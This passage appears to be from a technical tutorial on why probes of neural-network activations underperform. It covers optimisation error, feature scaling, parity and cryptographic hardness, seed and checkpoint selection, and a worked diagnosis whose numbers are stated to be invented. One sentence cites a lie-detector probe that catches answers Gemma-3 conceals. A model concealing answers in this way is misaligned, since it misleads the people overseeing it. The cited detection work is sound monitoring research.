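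Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders, whose features are supposed to correspond to concepts, are a better way to reduce the dimensions. They used 113 yes/no datasets, mostly with Gemma-2-9B, and 20 training set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples. For each dataset, they trained probes on the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the classes. Adding these probes to a set of ordinary methods did not improve average performance at any training size, even though the probes were selected for some datasets based on validation scores.

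The best penalty or number of components depends on the sample size, so researchers have to choose it again at each point of a learning curve. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each method. With more than 128 examples, they held out a fifth to compare the settings. With 13 to 128, they divided the examples into six parts and held out each in turn, and with 4 to 12, they held out every possible pair in turn. With two or three, they had too few examples to hold any out, so they chose by the training score.

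## Telling whether training failed to find a good probe

A researcher may choose a suitable probe family, label enough examples, and still get a poor probe because training never reached the best fit. This is optimisation error, and more labels won't remove it.

When training fails to find a good probe, the training score often shows it. An overfitted probe does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, while a probe with optimisation error usually does badly on both. A probe from a family that is too weak also does badly on both, but by Cover's count, a linear probe with fewer training texts than coordinates can normally fit any labels on those texts. If such a probe, fitted without a penalty, gets only 80% of its training texts right, its training hasn't finished.

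### A small signal beside a large coordinate

The log loss of a logistic regression is a convex function of the weights, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum with a higher loss than the global minimum. But the loss can curve much more sharply in one direction than in another, to the point where training barely moves along the flatter one.

Suppose a representation has two coordinates. The first, r₁, is 100 or −100 at random and has nothing to do with the concept. The second, r₂, is 0.01 or −0.01, and its sign matches a balanced label 95% of the time. The mutual information I(C;R) is 0.71 bits. The best possible probe is linear, with a weight of 294 on r₂ and zero on r₁.

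Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight by the step size times the slope of the loss. At zero weights, the curvature of the loss along each weight is a quarter of the coordinate's mean square, or 2,500 for r₁ and 0.000025 for r₂. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, called the condition number, is 10⁸. Any step size above 2/2,500, or 0.0008, makes the weight on r₁ overshoot by more each time, so training must use a smaller step size for both weights. The slope along the weight on r₂ is only 0.0045, so a step moves that weight by at most 0.0000036.

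After 10,000 steps, the weight on r₂ is about 0.036 and the loss is 0.9998 bits. Extracting half of the 0.71 bits takes about 23 million steps. Accuracy is also close to 50%. In a sample of 10,000 texts, r₁ will have a chance correlation of about 0.01 with the label, and after fitting it contributes 0.02 to the log-odds. r₂ still contributes only 0.0004, so the sign of r₁ determines every prediction.

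Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation makes both curvatures 0.25, so the condition number falls to 1. Ten steps of size 4 then bring the loss to 0.287 bits, against a minimum of 0.286. Because the rescaling is linear and invertible, it changes the training without changing the mutual information or the set of available linear probes.

Adam, a popular optimiser, adjusts for the size of each weight's slope, so it moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. This helps, but at the common learning rate of 0.001 a weight still takes about 294,000 steps to reach 294. In *Fast Compute for ML Optimization* (2026), Adam at that rate had not converged after 80 passes through the data, although the condition number was only about 50. Its final loss varied by a factor of six across learning rates.

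In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) give a convex example. They trained a single linear layer to find where a jagged line changes slope, given the line's height at 100 points. An exact solution exists, but the condition number grows at least as fast as the number of points to the power of 3.5, and the output was still visibly wrong at the corners after tens of thousands of steps. A deeper network also missed the corners. Training succeeded when they reduced the problem to three weights and then whitened the inputs, which means rescaling and rotating them so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable. The number of steps then no longer depended on the number of points.

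Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so it is easy to check whether training finished. The researcher standardises the coordinates using means and standard deviations from the training set, then refits the probe with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature as it runs. If the new training loss is clearly lower under the same penalty, the original run had not finished. In *Dynamical and Optimization Trade-offs of Levi–Civita Coordinates for Learned Close-Encounter Dynamics* (2026), a study of orbital motion, optimisers stalled on a fit with a condition number of 470,000. After whitening, L-BFGS reached the solution in two iterations and gradient descent in one, but Adam fell short of it at every learning rate tried.

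### Fixed recipes and frozen networks

When a probe stops training too early, the resulting error can be mistaken for a difference between two representations. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) re-examined a claim that extra training on unlabelled brain recordings greatly improves a network's features for detecting seizures. Their fixed recipe trained each linear probe for ten passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.0004. With 10,000 examples in batches of 256, those 400 steps would move a weight by only about 0.16.

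Two of the gains measured with this recipe were about 21 points of AUC. Both shrank when Johny and Sankoorikal tuned every probe with the same search over 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, using up to 500 passes through the training data. Much of the apparent advantage came from the original recipe suiting one set of features better than the other.

They also found that the original code left one frozen network in training mode, so dropout stayed on while the probe was being trained. It also read the vectors from a layer meant for reconstructing the input. Turning dropout off and reading the encoder's output instead raised the linear probe's AUC from 65.4 to 92.0.

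### Outlier activations and weight decay

A few coordinates in language models can be thousands of times larger than the rest. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) defines an activation as "massive" if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. Massive activations occur only at particular tokens. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that another kind of outlier, last-layer coordinates that are extreme for most inputs, helps models predict frequent words.

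Activation sizes differ greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with large outliers, one or two principal components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance. A learning rate that works for Llama may therefore fail for Qwen. A huge activation slows training even if it hardly varies, because it acts as a second, much larger constant term. Subtracting the mean removes this term.

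Most earlier probing work used raw activations, according to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), which standardised them to make layers easier to compare. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), the rate at which a probe recognised answers that Gemma-3 was concealing rose from 0.389 to 0.735 after standardisation. Slow training can't explain the improvement, because the probe was based on differences between averages and used no gradient descent. Before standardisation, a few very large coordinates had dominated its score.

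Small signals have a further problem if the training loss includes weight decay, a penalty τ times the squared length of the weight vector. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrote this penalty in terms of directions with equal variance. If λⱼ is the original variance along direction j, and vⱼ is how much one standard deviation along it changes the log-odds, the penalty is

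τ × (v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …).

In the two-coordinate example, the penalty for changing the log-odds by a given amount is 10⁸ times as large through r₂ as through r₁. With τ = 0.01, the best weight on r₂ is about 0.2 instead of 294, so r₂ changes the log-odds by only 0.002 and the chance correlation in r₁ again outweighs it. Longer training won't help, because these weights already minimise the penalised loss. After standardising, the probe can reach a log loss of 0.31 bits and 95% accuracy with the same penalty.

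Standardising doesn't always remove the imbalance, because the coordinates can still be correlated. If two standardised coordinates have a correlation of 0.9999 and the concept depends on their difference, the variance along the difference is about 20,000 times smaller than along the sum. Whitening also equalises these variances, but it needs a good estimate of how thousands of coordinates vary together. With few examples, some directions have almost no measured variance, and whitening amplifies them even though they may be pure noise. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that whitening raises leftover directions to full variance however small they were. Holstege and colleagues guard against this by adjusting the estimated variances before whitening.

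### A parity that training cannot find

Probes with hidden layers have a nonconvex loss, so even long training may miss a good solution. Suppose a representation R has 64 independent coordinates, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label C is the product of 8 of them, which is their parity (exclusive-or extended to 8 inputs). R determines C, so I(C;R) is 1 bit. A network with one hidden layer of about a hundred units can compute the parity of any subset of the coordinates, so the probe family contains a perfect probe, but the researcher doesn't know which 8 coordinates matter.

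There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 coordinates from 64. A wrong choice predicts each label correctly with probability ½, so every clean example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 40 examples, the expected number of wrong choices left is 0.004. A computer could find the right choice by checking all 4.4 billion against the data, so if training fails to find it, neither the probe family nor the number of examples is the cause.

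Gradient descent fails because the slope of the loss hardly depends on which subset is the right one. Write p(x) for the probe's output on input x, g(x) for the derivative of that output with respect to the weights, and h(x) for the label, 1 or −1. With squared loss, the gradient is

average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x).

Only the second term depends on the hidden subset. The labels from any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the 4.4 billion possible label functions are mutually uncorrelated, and no single function can correlate strongly with many of them. More exactly, the squared correlations of g with all the candidates add up to at most G², the average squared length of g. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that if H is the set of candidates,

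variance of the gradient across candidates ≤ G² / |H|,

and they prove the same for common classification losses.

The part of the gradient that depends on the subset is therefore typically at most G/66,500. A gradient estimated from B examples has random error of about G/√B, so distinguishing that part from the error would take billions of examples for a single step. A larger network doesn't avoid this, because the bound holds for any architecture.

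### Learning from averages

An older theory supports the same point for many other learning methods. A statistical query returns the average of some function of the input and label, to within a tolerance τ. Estimating such an average takes about 1/τ² examples. A gradient is a list of these averages. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* builds on a theorem that no method restricted to statistical queries can efficiently learn a large class of uncorrelated functions.

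For example, averages over 10,000 examples are accurate to about 0.01. For any function with values between −1 and 1, at most 10,000 of the 4.4 billion subsets would give an average that differs by more than 0.01 from the average under coin-flip labels. A query whose result is within 0.01 of the coin-flip average therefore rules out at most 10,000 subsets, and eliminating all 4.4 billion could take more than 440,000 queries. This lower bound is weak for neural networks because the gradient of a network with 6,000 weights contains 6,000 averages, so it counts as 6,000 queries.

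The argument also doesn't prove that gradient training can never learn parity. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that gradients on individual inputs, unlike their average, can reveal the subset to a suitable algorithm, and suggests that carefully chosen starting weights might make random parities learnable. Ordinary probes aren't set up that way, so experiments are the better guide in practice.

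Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to compute parities of random subsets containing about half of the coordinates. With around 30 coordinates, the networks' accuracy stayed at chance for as long as it was reasonable to run them. In another experiment, each input was a group of images of sloping lines, and the label was the parity of their directions. A network trained only on this label succeeded with one or two images but failed with three, even after 20,000 steps. When the network was also trained on labels for each line's direction, 2,500 steps were enough. This is another reason to train separate probes for a concept's suspected ingredients.

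Training can find smaller parities. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks of many designs learned parities of subsets of two to four coordinates out of 10, 20 or 30 within 100,000 steps, in at least a fifth of runs at the best learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the total number of coordinates, with an exponent proportional to the size of the subset. The largest of these problems, with 4 coordinates out of 30, has 27,405 possible subsets. The example with 8 out of 64 has about 160,000 times as many.

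In these runs, loss and accuracy hardly changed for most of training while the weights on the relevant coordinates kept growing, and then the error suddenly fell to zero. With small training sets, some networks memorised the labels first and generalised only much later. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a probe has finished learning, and stopping when the validation score levels off can end a run too soon.

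### Too few steps or too few examples

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, shows how the training score separates optimisation error from overfitting. A small transformer had to learn the parity of 9 out of 18 coordinates in at most 10,000 steps:

| Training examples | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
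| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |

The network memorised the labels when trained on 2,400 examples, but it couldn't fit a training set of 80,000 in the steps allowed. When Paren raised the limit to 100,000 steps, the network trained on 80,000 examples scored 100% on both the training and test sets. If accuracy falls as the researcher adds examples, the larger training sets may therefore need more steps.

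### Why noisy labels make parity hard

When parity labels contain no noise, Gaussian elimination can find the hidden subset of coordinates without using gradients. If 1 is written as the bit 0 and −1 as the bit 1, the label's bit is 1 when the sum of the hidden coordinates' bits is odd and 0 when it is even. Each example then gives a linear equation modulo 2 with 64 unknowns, which record whether each coordinate belongs to the subset. About 70 examples nearly always contain 64 independent equations, and Gaussian elimination solves them almost instantly by adding equations to cancel unknowns.

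Noise accumulates when equations are added. If each label is wrong with probability η, Blum and colleagues show that the sum of s labels is correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ.

Isolating one unknown typically means adding about 32 of the 64 equations. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the sum is right only 51.7% of the time, and if 25% are wrong, it is practically no better than chance.

With 64 coordinates and 5% noise, the researcher can still find the right subset by repeatedly drawing 64 random examples, solving for the subset, and checking the solution, because about one set in 27 has no wrong labels. With 4,096 coordinates, the chance of drawing a set with no wrong labels is about 10⁻⁹¹. Checking every subset of 8 coordinates is no longer practical either, since there are about 2 × 10²⁴ of them, although about a hundred correctly labeled examples would still be enough to identify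 the right one.

For parities of unlimited size, Blum and colleagues found a method whose time and number of examples grow as 2 to the power of n/log n for n coordinates, up to a constant in the exponent, which is only slightly better than trying every subset. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) still calls this the best known running time. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) describes a later method that needs far fewer examples but more time. Cryptographers have relied on the difficulty of noisy parity since the early 1990s, but it remains unproven. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026) notes that existing proofs linking it to other hard problems don't rule out a much faster algorithm at the noise levels used in cryptography.

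### Random seeds

Retraining a nonconvex probe from different random starting weights takes little compute and can help show whether training failed to find a good one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* trained each type of probe for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks from 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. Compared with the median seed, this lowered a weighted test error by an average of 0.008 across probe types, although the median reduction was only 0.003. Choosing a better architecture mattered more, since the median seed's error was 0.064 for a linear probe on averaged token scores and 0.025 for the best type.

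The seed that did best on the test data was often much better than the one chosen by validation. Reporting its test score as the result would be unfair, because that score was used to choose the seed, but the gap shows that training sometimes finds better probes than those chosen by validation. The validation and test prompts also came from different sources, which makes the best seed harder to identify using validation data.

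The best way to tell whether training failed is to compare training losses across random seeds. If the losses differ widely, the worse runs missed a better fit that the probe family contains. If they agree, that is reassuring for a linear probe but not for a nonlinear one, since every seed can miss the same hidden parity. Barak and colleagues found no run that succeeded early by luck in a million tries, so restarting is a poor substitute for training longer.

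### Choosing the checkpoint

Training may also find a good probe and then discard it. Software often saves the weights after each pass through the data and keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score. With early stopping turned on, scikit-learn's neural-network classifier selects the checkpoint by accuracy, even if the researcher will judge the probe by log loss.

This caused the false gains that Liang and colleagues found when they gave probes routing signals that contained nothing new. To isolate the cause, they trained each probe for 100 passes and compared two checkpoints from the same run. The routing signals seemed to help in 50 of the 120 tests at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, but in none at the checkpoint with the lowest validation log loss. The number of apparent gains also fell from 83 to none with a separately written probe, and from 80 to none when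 random numbers replaced the routing signals.

Accuracy can level off long before log loss does. For the baseline probe, which had no routing signals, the best checkpoint by accuracy came at pass 18 on average, and the best by log loss came at pass 56. For the probe with routing signals, they came at passes 37 and 42. Selecting by accuracy therefore left the baseline undertrained. Its log loss was 0.0264 nats above that of the true probabilities, compared with 0.0007 when the checkpoint was selected by log loss. This undertraining accounted for most of the apparent gain from adding routing signals.

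Selecting by log loss didn't make the comparison sensitive. When Liang and colleagues added a real signal of about 0.005 nats, the corrected comparison missed it in all 20 trials in each of two settings.

### Encodings that no efficient probe can read

Researchers believe that some representations have no practical probe, regardless of the training method. The standard examples come from cryptography. A one-way function f is easy to compute, but given f(x), no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but modern cryptography depends on them.

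Suppose f is a one-way function that is invertible in principle, and a representation stores f(x) and a randomly chosen set of bit positions in x. Let the concept be whether an odd number of the bits at those positions are 1. The representation determines x and therefore the concept, so I(C;R) is 1 bit. Yet Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989 that any efficient method of predicting this parity noticeably better than chance could be used to invert f.

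The usual definition allows the attacker any advice that fits in a reasonable amount of memory, including the weights of a neural network. So even the best possible weights fail, and the excess loss is approximation error for every probe family of practical size. In contrast, if text is encrypted with a fixed secret key, a small program that contains the key can decrypt it. A large enough probe family therefore contains a good probe, but finding it from labelled examples would mean breaking the cipher.

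Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define measures of information for readers with limited computing time. Applied to a probe, the definition considers every program P that can predict a dataset's labels from its representations within a time limit T. The best program minimises

length of P in bits + average of log₂(1 / the probability P gives to the labels).

The length of that program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that a reader with limited computing time can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the uncertainty that remains. Unlike the definition of usable information, this one also counts the length of the probe's description.

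A pseudorandom generator shows how these measures differ from Shannon entropy. It stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that has only as much Shannon entropy as the seed. But no efficient test can distinguish the sequence from coin flips, so its time-bounded entropy is close to its full length. Its epiplexity is close to zero because an observer with limited compute can learn no pattern in it.

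For a balanced concept and a large dataset, the definitions give:

| How the representation carries the concept | H(C\|R) per label | Time-bounded entropy per label | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along one direction, without noise | 0 | near 0 | a short program plus its weights |
| As the parity of 8 of 64 coordinates | 0 | near 0 | a short program plus 32 bits to name the subset |
| Behind a one-way function | 0 | about 1 bit | near 0 |
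| Not at all | 1 bit | 1 bit | near 0 |

A reader with limited time cannot tell the one-way function from the empty representation. The hidden parity, however, counts as easy, because the time limit applies to running the program, not finding it. Usable information has the same limitation, since it is a full bit for any probe family that can compute the parity. Finzi and colleagues mention that the programs could be restricted to those a given training procedure can reach, which would bring the measure closer to what a researcher can get from a probe.

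In practice, estimates of epiplexity depend on training. A simple estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, which is much like the extra bits the online code uses while the network learns. If training stalls on a hidden parity, the loss stays at 1 bit, so the estimated epiplexity is zero and the labels look random.

### Whether trained networks contain such encodings

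Ordinary training is unlikely to hide a concept this thoroughly if later layers use it. Those layers must decode the concept with a limited number of simple operations, using weights that gradient descent found, so a probe of practical size can decode it too. That probe may still be hard to learn from a few thousand labels, since the network itself may have trained on trillions of tokens.

A concept that the network doesn't use can be as hard to probe for as a cipher is to break. Suppose the text contains an encrypted message, and the concept is whether the message is a question. The injectivity theorem implies that the last token's vector determines the whole text, so if the key is fixed, the mutual information between the vector and the concept is at its maximum. Yet no practical probe will find the answer. The difficulty comes from the encryption rather than the network, so a classifier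 reading the text directly would also fail. This can't explain a probe's failure on concepts that people or ordinary classifiers can easily label from the text.

The cause of failure is less certain when a probe tries to recover details of a long prompt. The last token's vector determines these details in exact arithmetic, but Badger's trained reader recovered very few of them. The layout of the vectors, limited precision or the reader's training may explain this. No one has shown that recovery is hard in the cryptographic sense.

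Milder versions, such as parities of a few features, are more plausible. Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent natural tasks contain parts that resemble parity. Someone can also scramble a representation on purpose. Tschannen's group did this by training an encoder adversarially, but only to defeat linear classifiers.

The network's behaviour gives the best evidence that a practical probe exists. If the network's output reliably depends on the concept, and replacing the activations at the probed layer with those from another text changes the output accordingly, then the later layers can extract the concept from those activations. A researcher can initialise a probe with copies of those later layers and fine-tune it, as long as it receives the same token vectors that they do. If this probe succeeds where one trained from random weights failed, then a good probe existed and the earlier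 training failed to find it.

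## Tracing a disappointing accuracy to its cause: a worked diagnosis

A poor probe often has several causes, so it helps to measure how much each one contributes. The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 2,000 labelled texts, half of them questions, and a linear probe whose input is the last token's vector of 4,096 standardised coordinates. The probe is right on 82% of new texts. Its log loss is 0.60 bits, and recalibration barely changes this, so overconfidence isn't the problem. The vector leaves 0.09 bits of uncertainty about the label, so I(C;R) is 0.91 bits and a perfect probe would be right at least 95.5% of the time.

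With more coordinates than texts, a plain logistic regression would have no finite best fit. Her probe family therefore has a limit on the length of the weight vector. Four losses on new texts then split the excess:

| Predictor | Loss in bits | Added loss | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True p(C\|R) | 0.09 | | |
| Best linear probe, given unlimited data | 0.34 | 0.25 | approximation |
| Exact best linear fit to the 2,000 texts | 0.52 | 0.18 | estimation |
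| The probe she trained | 0.60 | 0.08 | optimisation |

The excess loss is 0.51 bits. About half of it comes from using a linear family, a third from having too few labels, and the rest from unfinished training. She can measure the losses in the last two rows directly on a test set, but she has to estimate the first two.

### Estimating the lowest possible loss

Suppose many people label each text as a question or not. They all agree on 91% of the texts and split evenly on the other 9%. Given the text, the uncertainty about one person's label is 1 bit for the disputed 9% and zero for the rest, or 0.09 bits on average. The vector determines the text (by the injectivity theorem), so H(C|R) is also 0.09 bits. The best guess is right on half of the disputed texts, so the highest possible accuracy is 95.5%.

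Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, estimate the best achievable scores in this way. Write η for the true probability of a "yes" label for a text, which the share of people who say "yes" approximates. The lowest error rate is the average of the smaller of η and 1 − η. For a researcher who reports AUC, they prove that

best AUC = 1 − average of min(η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η)) / (2θ(1 − θ)),

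where η and η′ belong to two texts drawn independently and θ is the share of positives. In this case the best AUC is 0.996, although the best accuracy is only 95.5%. With balanced classes and exact values of η for 1,000 texts, their guarantee puts the estimated error rate within 2.1 points of the true one with 95% probability. Using only a few labellers makes the estimate too low. If 90% of people would say "yes" to a text, three labellers agree unanimously 73% of the time, and the text then looks undisputed.

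An estimate computed from labelled vectors needs a different check, since nobody knows the true value for real data. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (2021) gets around this by adding label noise. If the researcher replaces a share ρ of balanced yes/no labels with random ones, the lowest possible error must rise from e to

e + ρ(½ − e).

If the lowest achievable error on a two-class task is 4.5%, replacing a fifth of the labels at random should raise it to 13.6%. The error should rise linearly with the fraction of labels replaced, so an estimator that doesn't show this is wrong, even though the true starting error is unknown. *FeeBee* compared seven estimators on six image and text datasets. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) gives the general formula for any number of classes and reports that an estimator based on each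 point's single nearest neighbour did at least as well as the others.

### Fitting the same family exactly

To find the optimisation error, the researcher refits the probe with an exact solver under the same weight limit. The training loss falls from 0.41 to 0.16 bits, and the loss on new texts falls from 0.60 to 0.52. Only about a third of the improvement carries over to new texts, because much of the rest comes from fitting chance features of the training sample.

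Publications differ on which of these two drops to call the optimisation error. *A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning* (2020) uses the drop in loss on new data, as Bottou and Bousquet do, which gives 0.08 bits here. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the drop in training loss, which gives 0.25 bits. Under the training-loss definition, the sum of the parts is only an upper bound on the excess, and it includes double the statistical error, which accounts for the difference between training losses and true ones.

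She also reruns her original code with five random seeds, and the losses on new texts all lie between 0.59 and 0.61. Every run used the same step size and number of steps, so all five stopped equally early, and their agreement is not evidence of convergence. The exact solver is a better test. A probe with hidden layers has no exact solver, so the lowest training loss among many long runs is only an upper limit on the training loss of the best fit.

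### Extrapolating the learning curve

With unlimited labels, the loss of the exact fit would fall to that of the best linear probe, 0.34 bits. Its loss is 0.70 bits with 1,000 labels and 0.52 bits with 2,000. An estimate of the limit from these two losses depends on how fast the estimation error is assumed to shrink.

*Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) recounts a classical result. If the true log-odds are linear and the number of labels n is large compared with the number of weights d, then 2n times the estimation error in nats follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. The average estimation error is therefore d/(2n) nats, and doubling the labels halves it. If the true log-odds aren't linear, the distribution is different. For 4,096 weights without a weight limit, the formula gives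 an error of 0.18 bits at about 16,400 labels. That is only four labels per weight, so the real requirement is probably higher. Her probe reaches the same error with 2,000 labels because of the weight limit.

Worst-case guarantees, such as the one by Xu and colleagues, shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. Both rates fit her two measurements:

| Labels | Error shrinks as 1/n | Error shrinks as 1/√n |
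|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2,000 (measured) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 4,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited | 0.34 | 0.09 |

The first rate leaves 0.25 bits of approximation error, and the second leaves essentially none. With only two points, she can't tell whether a linear probe is too weak or just needs more data. At 8,000 labels the predictions differ by 0.08 bits, which is enough to detect with a test set of several thousand texts.

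Real learning curves may follow neither formula. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) collected learning curves for classifiers on 265 tabular datasets and found that about 14% departed significantly from the expected shape, in which more data always helps but each addition helps less. The share was 5.3% for logistic regression and 27.9% for neural networks, and rescaling the inputs seldom fixed the problem. A researcher therefore also needs a rule for deciding when a curve has levelled off. Checkervarty used the smallest training size after which no further doubling raised AUC by more than 0.01. Even with eight random draws per size, the gain from one size to the next had a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01, so the levelling-off point could move by one step.

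A common shortcut skips the curve and uses the training loss of the best fit in place of the best linear loss. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, did this for linear probes on 169 image encoders. They attributed the probe's training error to the limits of the encoder and the probe family, and the rise in error on held-out images to finite probe data. That rise had become the largest source of error in recent encoders. It also explained why rankings changed with the number of labels. One encoder beat another by 76% to 74% accuracy with all the labels, but lost by 37% to 63% with three labels per class.

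The shortcut is reasonable for ImageNet, the large dataset they used, but it fails here. Using the exact fit's training loss of 0.16 bits would put the approximation error at 0.07 bits instead of 0.25, and the estimation error at 0.36 instead of 0.18. The researcher would then collect more labels, even though half of her problem comes from using a linear probe.

### Planting a concept with known information

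She plants a concept so that she has a case where she knows the answer. For each text, she tosses a coin and records the result as a new label C, either 1 or −1. She makes a noisy copy B by flipping the sign of C in 1.1% of texts. She then takes the real activation vector and replaces its component along one chosen direction with aB, where a is a fixed size. The rest of the vector stays as it was and is unrelated to C.

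Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, use the same kind of noisy copy to set the mutual information in real data. With a flip rate β,

information = H(C) × (1 − h(β)),

which is 0.91 bits here, the same as for the real concept. The best linear probe for the planted concept has a loss of 0.09 bits, so the approximation error is zero by construction.

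She chooses a so that doubling the labels helps about as much as it did for questions. The exact fit then scores 0.43 bits with 1,000 labels and 0.26 with 2,000. Assuming the error shrinks as 1/n, the curve ends at the correct value of 0.09, while assuming 1/√n gives −0.15, which is impossible. This supports the estimate of 0.34 for the real concept, although that concept has a nonlinear part and so may behave differently. Her original training code scores 0.35 on the planted concept with 2,000 labels, 0.09 worse than the exact fit, so it has the same fault there.

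In a second version, she plants an exclusive-or to test her nonlinear probes. She draws a fresh random sign S and replaces two components of the vector with Sa and SaB. The information about B is again 0.91 bits, but a linear probe can use none of it. If her nonlinear probes also miss it with the labels she has, their failure on a real concept is only weak evidence that the concept isn't encoded this way.

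Every test that plants a signal also needs a blank run without one. When Liang and colleagues planted a weak signal in one vision model's routing data, the comparison that chose checkpoints by accuracy reported a gain in 16 of 20 runs, but it also reported a gain in 11 of 20 runs when pure noise replaced the signal. A permutation test, which compared the real result with results for reassigned routing data, detected a signal of about 0.005 nats in 11 of 20 runs in one setting and 10 of 20 in another. On blank data, it gave at most one false alarm in 20.

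Planting a concept can also test mutual information estimators. Lee and Rhee built pairs of images, or of BERT embeddings of film reviews, that shared only their class, so the true mutual information was 1 bit for one balanced yes/no class and 4 bits for a grid of four independent images. They found no estimator that was best on every type of data, and larger networks did not reliably give better estimates. Estimates were often badly wrong for the lower layers of ResNet-50 and much better for the upper ones. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) ran the same benchmark from 2 to 10 bits. One estimator nearly matched the best on artificial Gaussian data but did worse on images and text, so a researcher should test estimators by planting the concept in her own activations.

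### Widening the family until it stops helping

Suppose the researcher labels another 6,000 texts. The exact linear fit now scores 0.39 bits, in line with the 1/n curve. With the same 8,000 labels, a probe with one learned product scores 0.24, a network with 64 hidden units 0.27 and one with 256 hidden units 0.31. Both networks overfit, so their scores are poor estimates of what the best probe in each family could achieve.

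No probe's true loss can be below H(C|R), so H(C|R) is at most 0.24 bits. At least 0.10 of the 0.34 bits that the best linear probe loses is therefore approximation error, even if the figure of 0.09 is wrong. Whether the other 0.15 bits, between 0.09 and 0.24, are also approximation error depends on the 0.09 figure, because none of her probes has extracted them.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, show how to check such a ladder of probes, and how hard the checks are to pass. A layer of an image network reads its input in small patches, and they measured how well a decoder could reconstruct each patch from the layer's output for it. They scored each decoder by R², the share of variance it reconstructs on held-out patches. The basic decoder was linear and had an exact solution, which removed optimisation error. The larger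 decoders added a hidden layer 1, 4 or 16 times as wide as the layer's output. Training started each of these at the linear solution, so a bad random start could not make a larger decoder look worse.

They set two conditions in advance:

- Saturation: going from 4 to 16 times the width changes R² by less than 0.01, in at least 80% of cases.
- Shuffled targets: a decoder trained on randomly reassigned patches has an R² below 0.1, in at least 90% of cases.

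Spiridonov and colleagues tested 60 cases, using four layers from each of five networks with three sets of weights per layer. Only 63% met the first condition and 58% the second, so the study failed both of its own checks. All 21 cases in which the layer's output had room for the main variation in its input were saturated, compared with 44% of the other 39. They therefore treat their scores for narrow layers as lower bounds. Comparisons between trained and random weights were steadier, and the difference had the same sign for the linear and the widest decoder in 18 of 20.

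For a yes/no concept, the shuffled-label check has to score the probe on new texts, because a linear probe can fit 2,000 shuffled labels perfectly in training. If the probe does clearly better than chance on the new texts, the training and test sets probably share duplicates, or the code leaks labels between them.

The study also compared its R² scores with the exact amount of information each encoder kept. To compute that amount, it used black-and-white patches of 3 × 3 pixels, which have at most 512 possible values. It added noise to the encoder's output because nearly every encoder would otherwise keep all the information. The rank correlation between R² and the information kept was 0.85 for the linear decoder, 0.90 for the decoder with a hidden layer and 0.97 for the best possible decoder.

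Despite these high correlations, errors remain in the comparison that researchers care about most. When one encoder had been trained on a classification task and the other was random, the linear decoder identified the more informative one in only 67.8% of pairs, and the best possible decoder in 90.1%. In Gaussian models of real layers, one set of trained filters carried 206 bits about its input, while random filters carried 261. In two other layers, the trained filters also carried less information than the random ones but had a higher R² at low noise. R² gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance, while mutual information counts every direction that can be distinguished from the noise. Ranking layers by probe score can therefore give a different order from ranking them by information, even when every decoder is optimal.

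### Reading the symptoms

The measurements above suggest causes according to this pattern:

| Likely cause | Training loss | Loss on new texts | More labels | Wider family | Across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family too weak | high | similar to training | soon stop helping | lowers both losses | similar |
| Too few labels | low | much higher | lower it | often raises it | similar, but varies with the sample |
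| Unfinished training | above that of an exact or longer fit | high | change little, or raise training loss | unpredictable | often varied for hidden layers |
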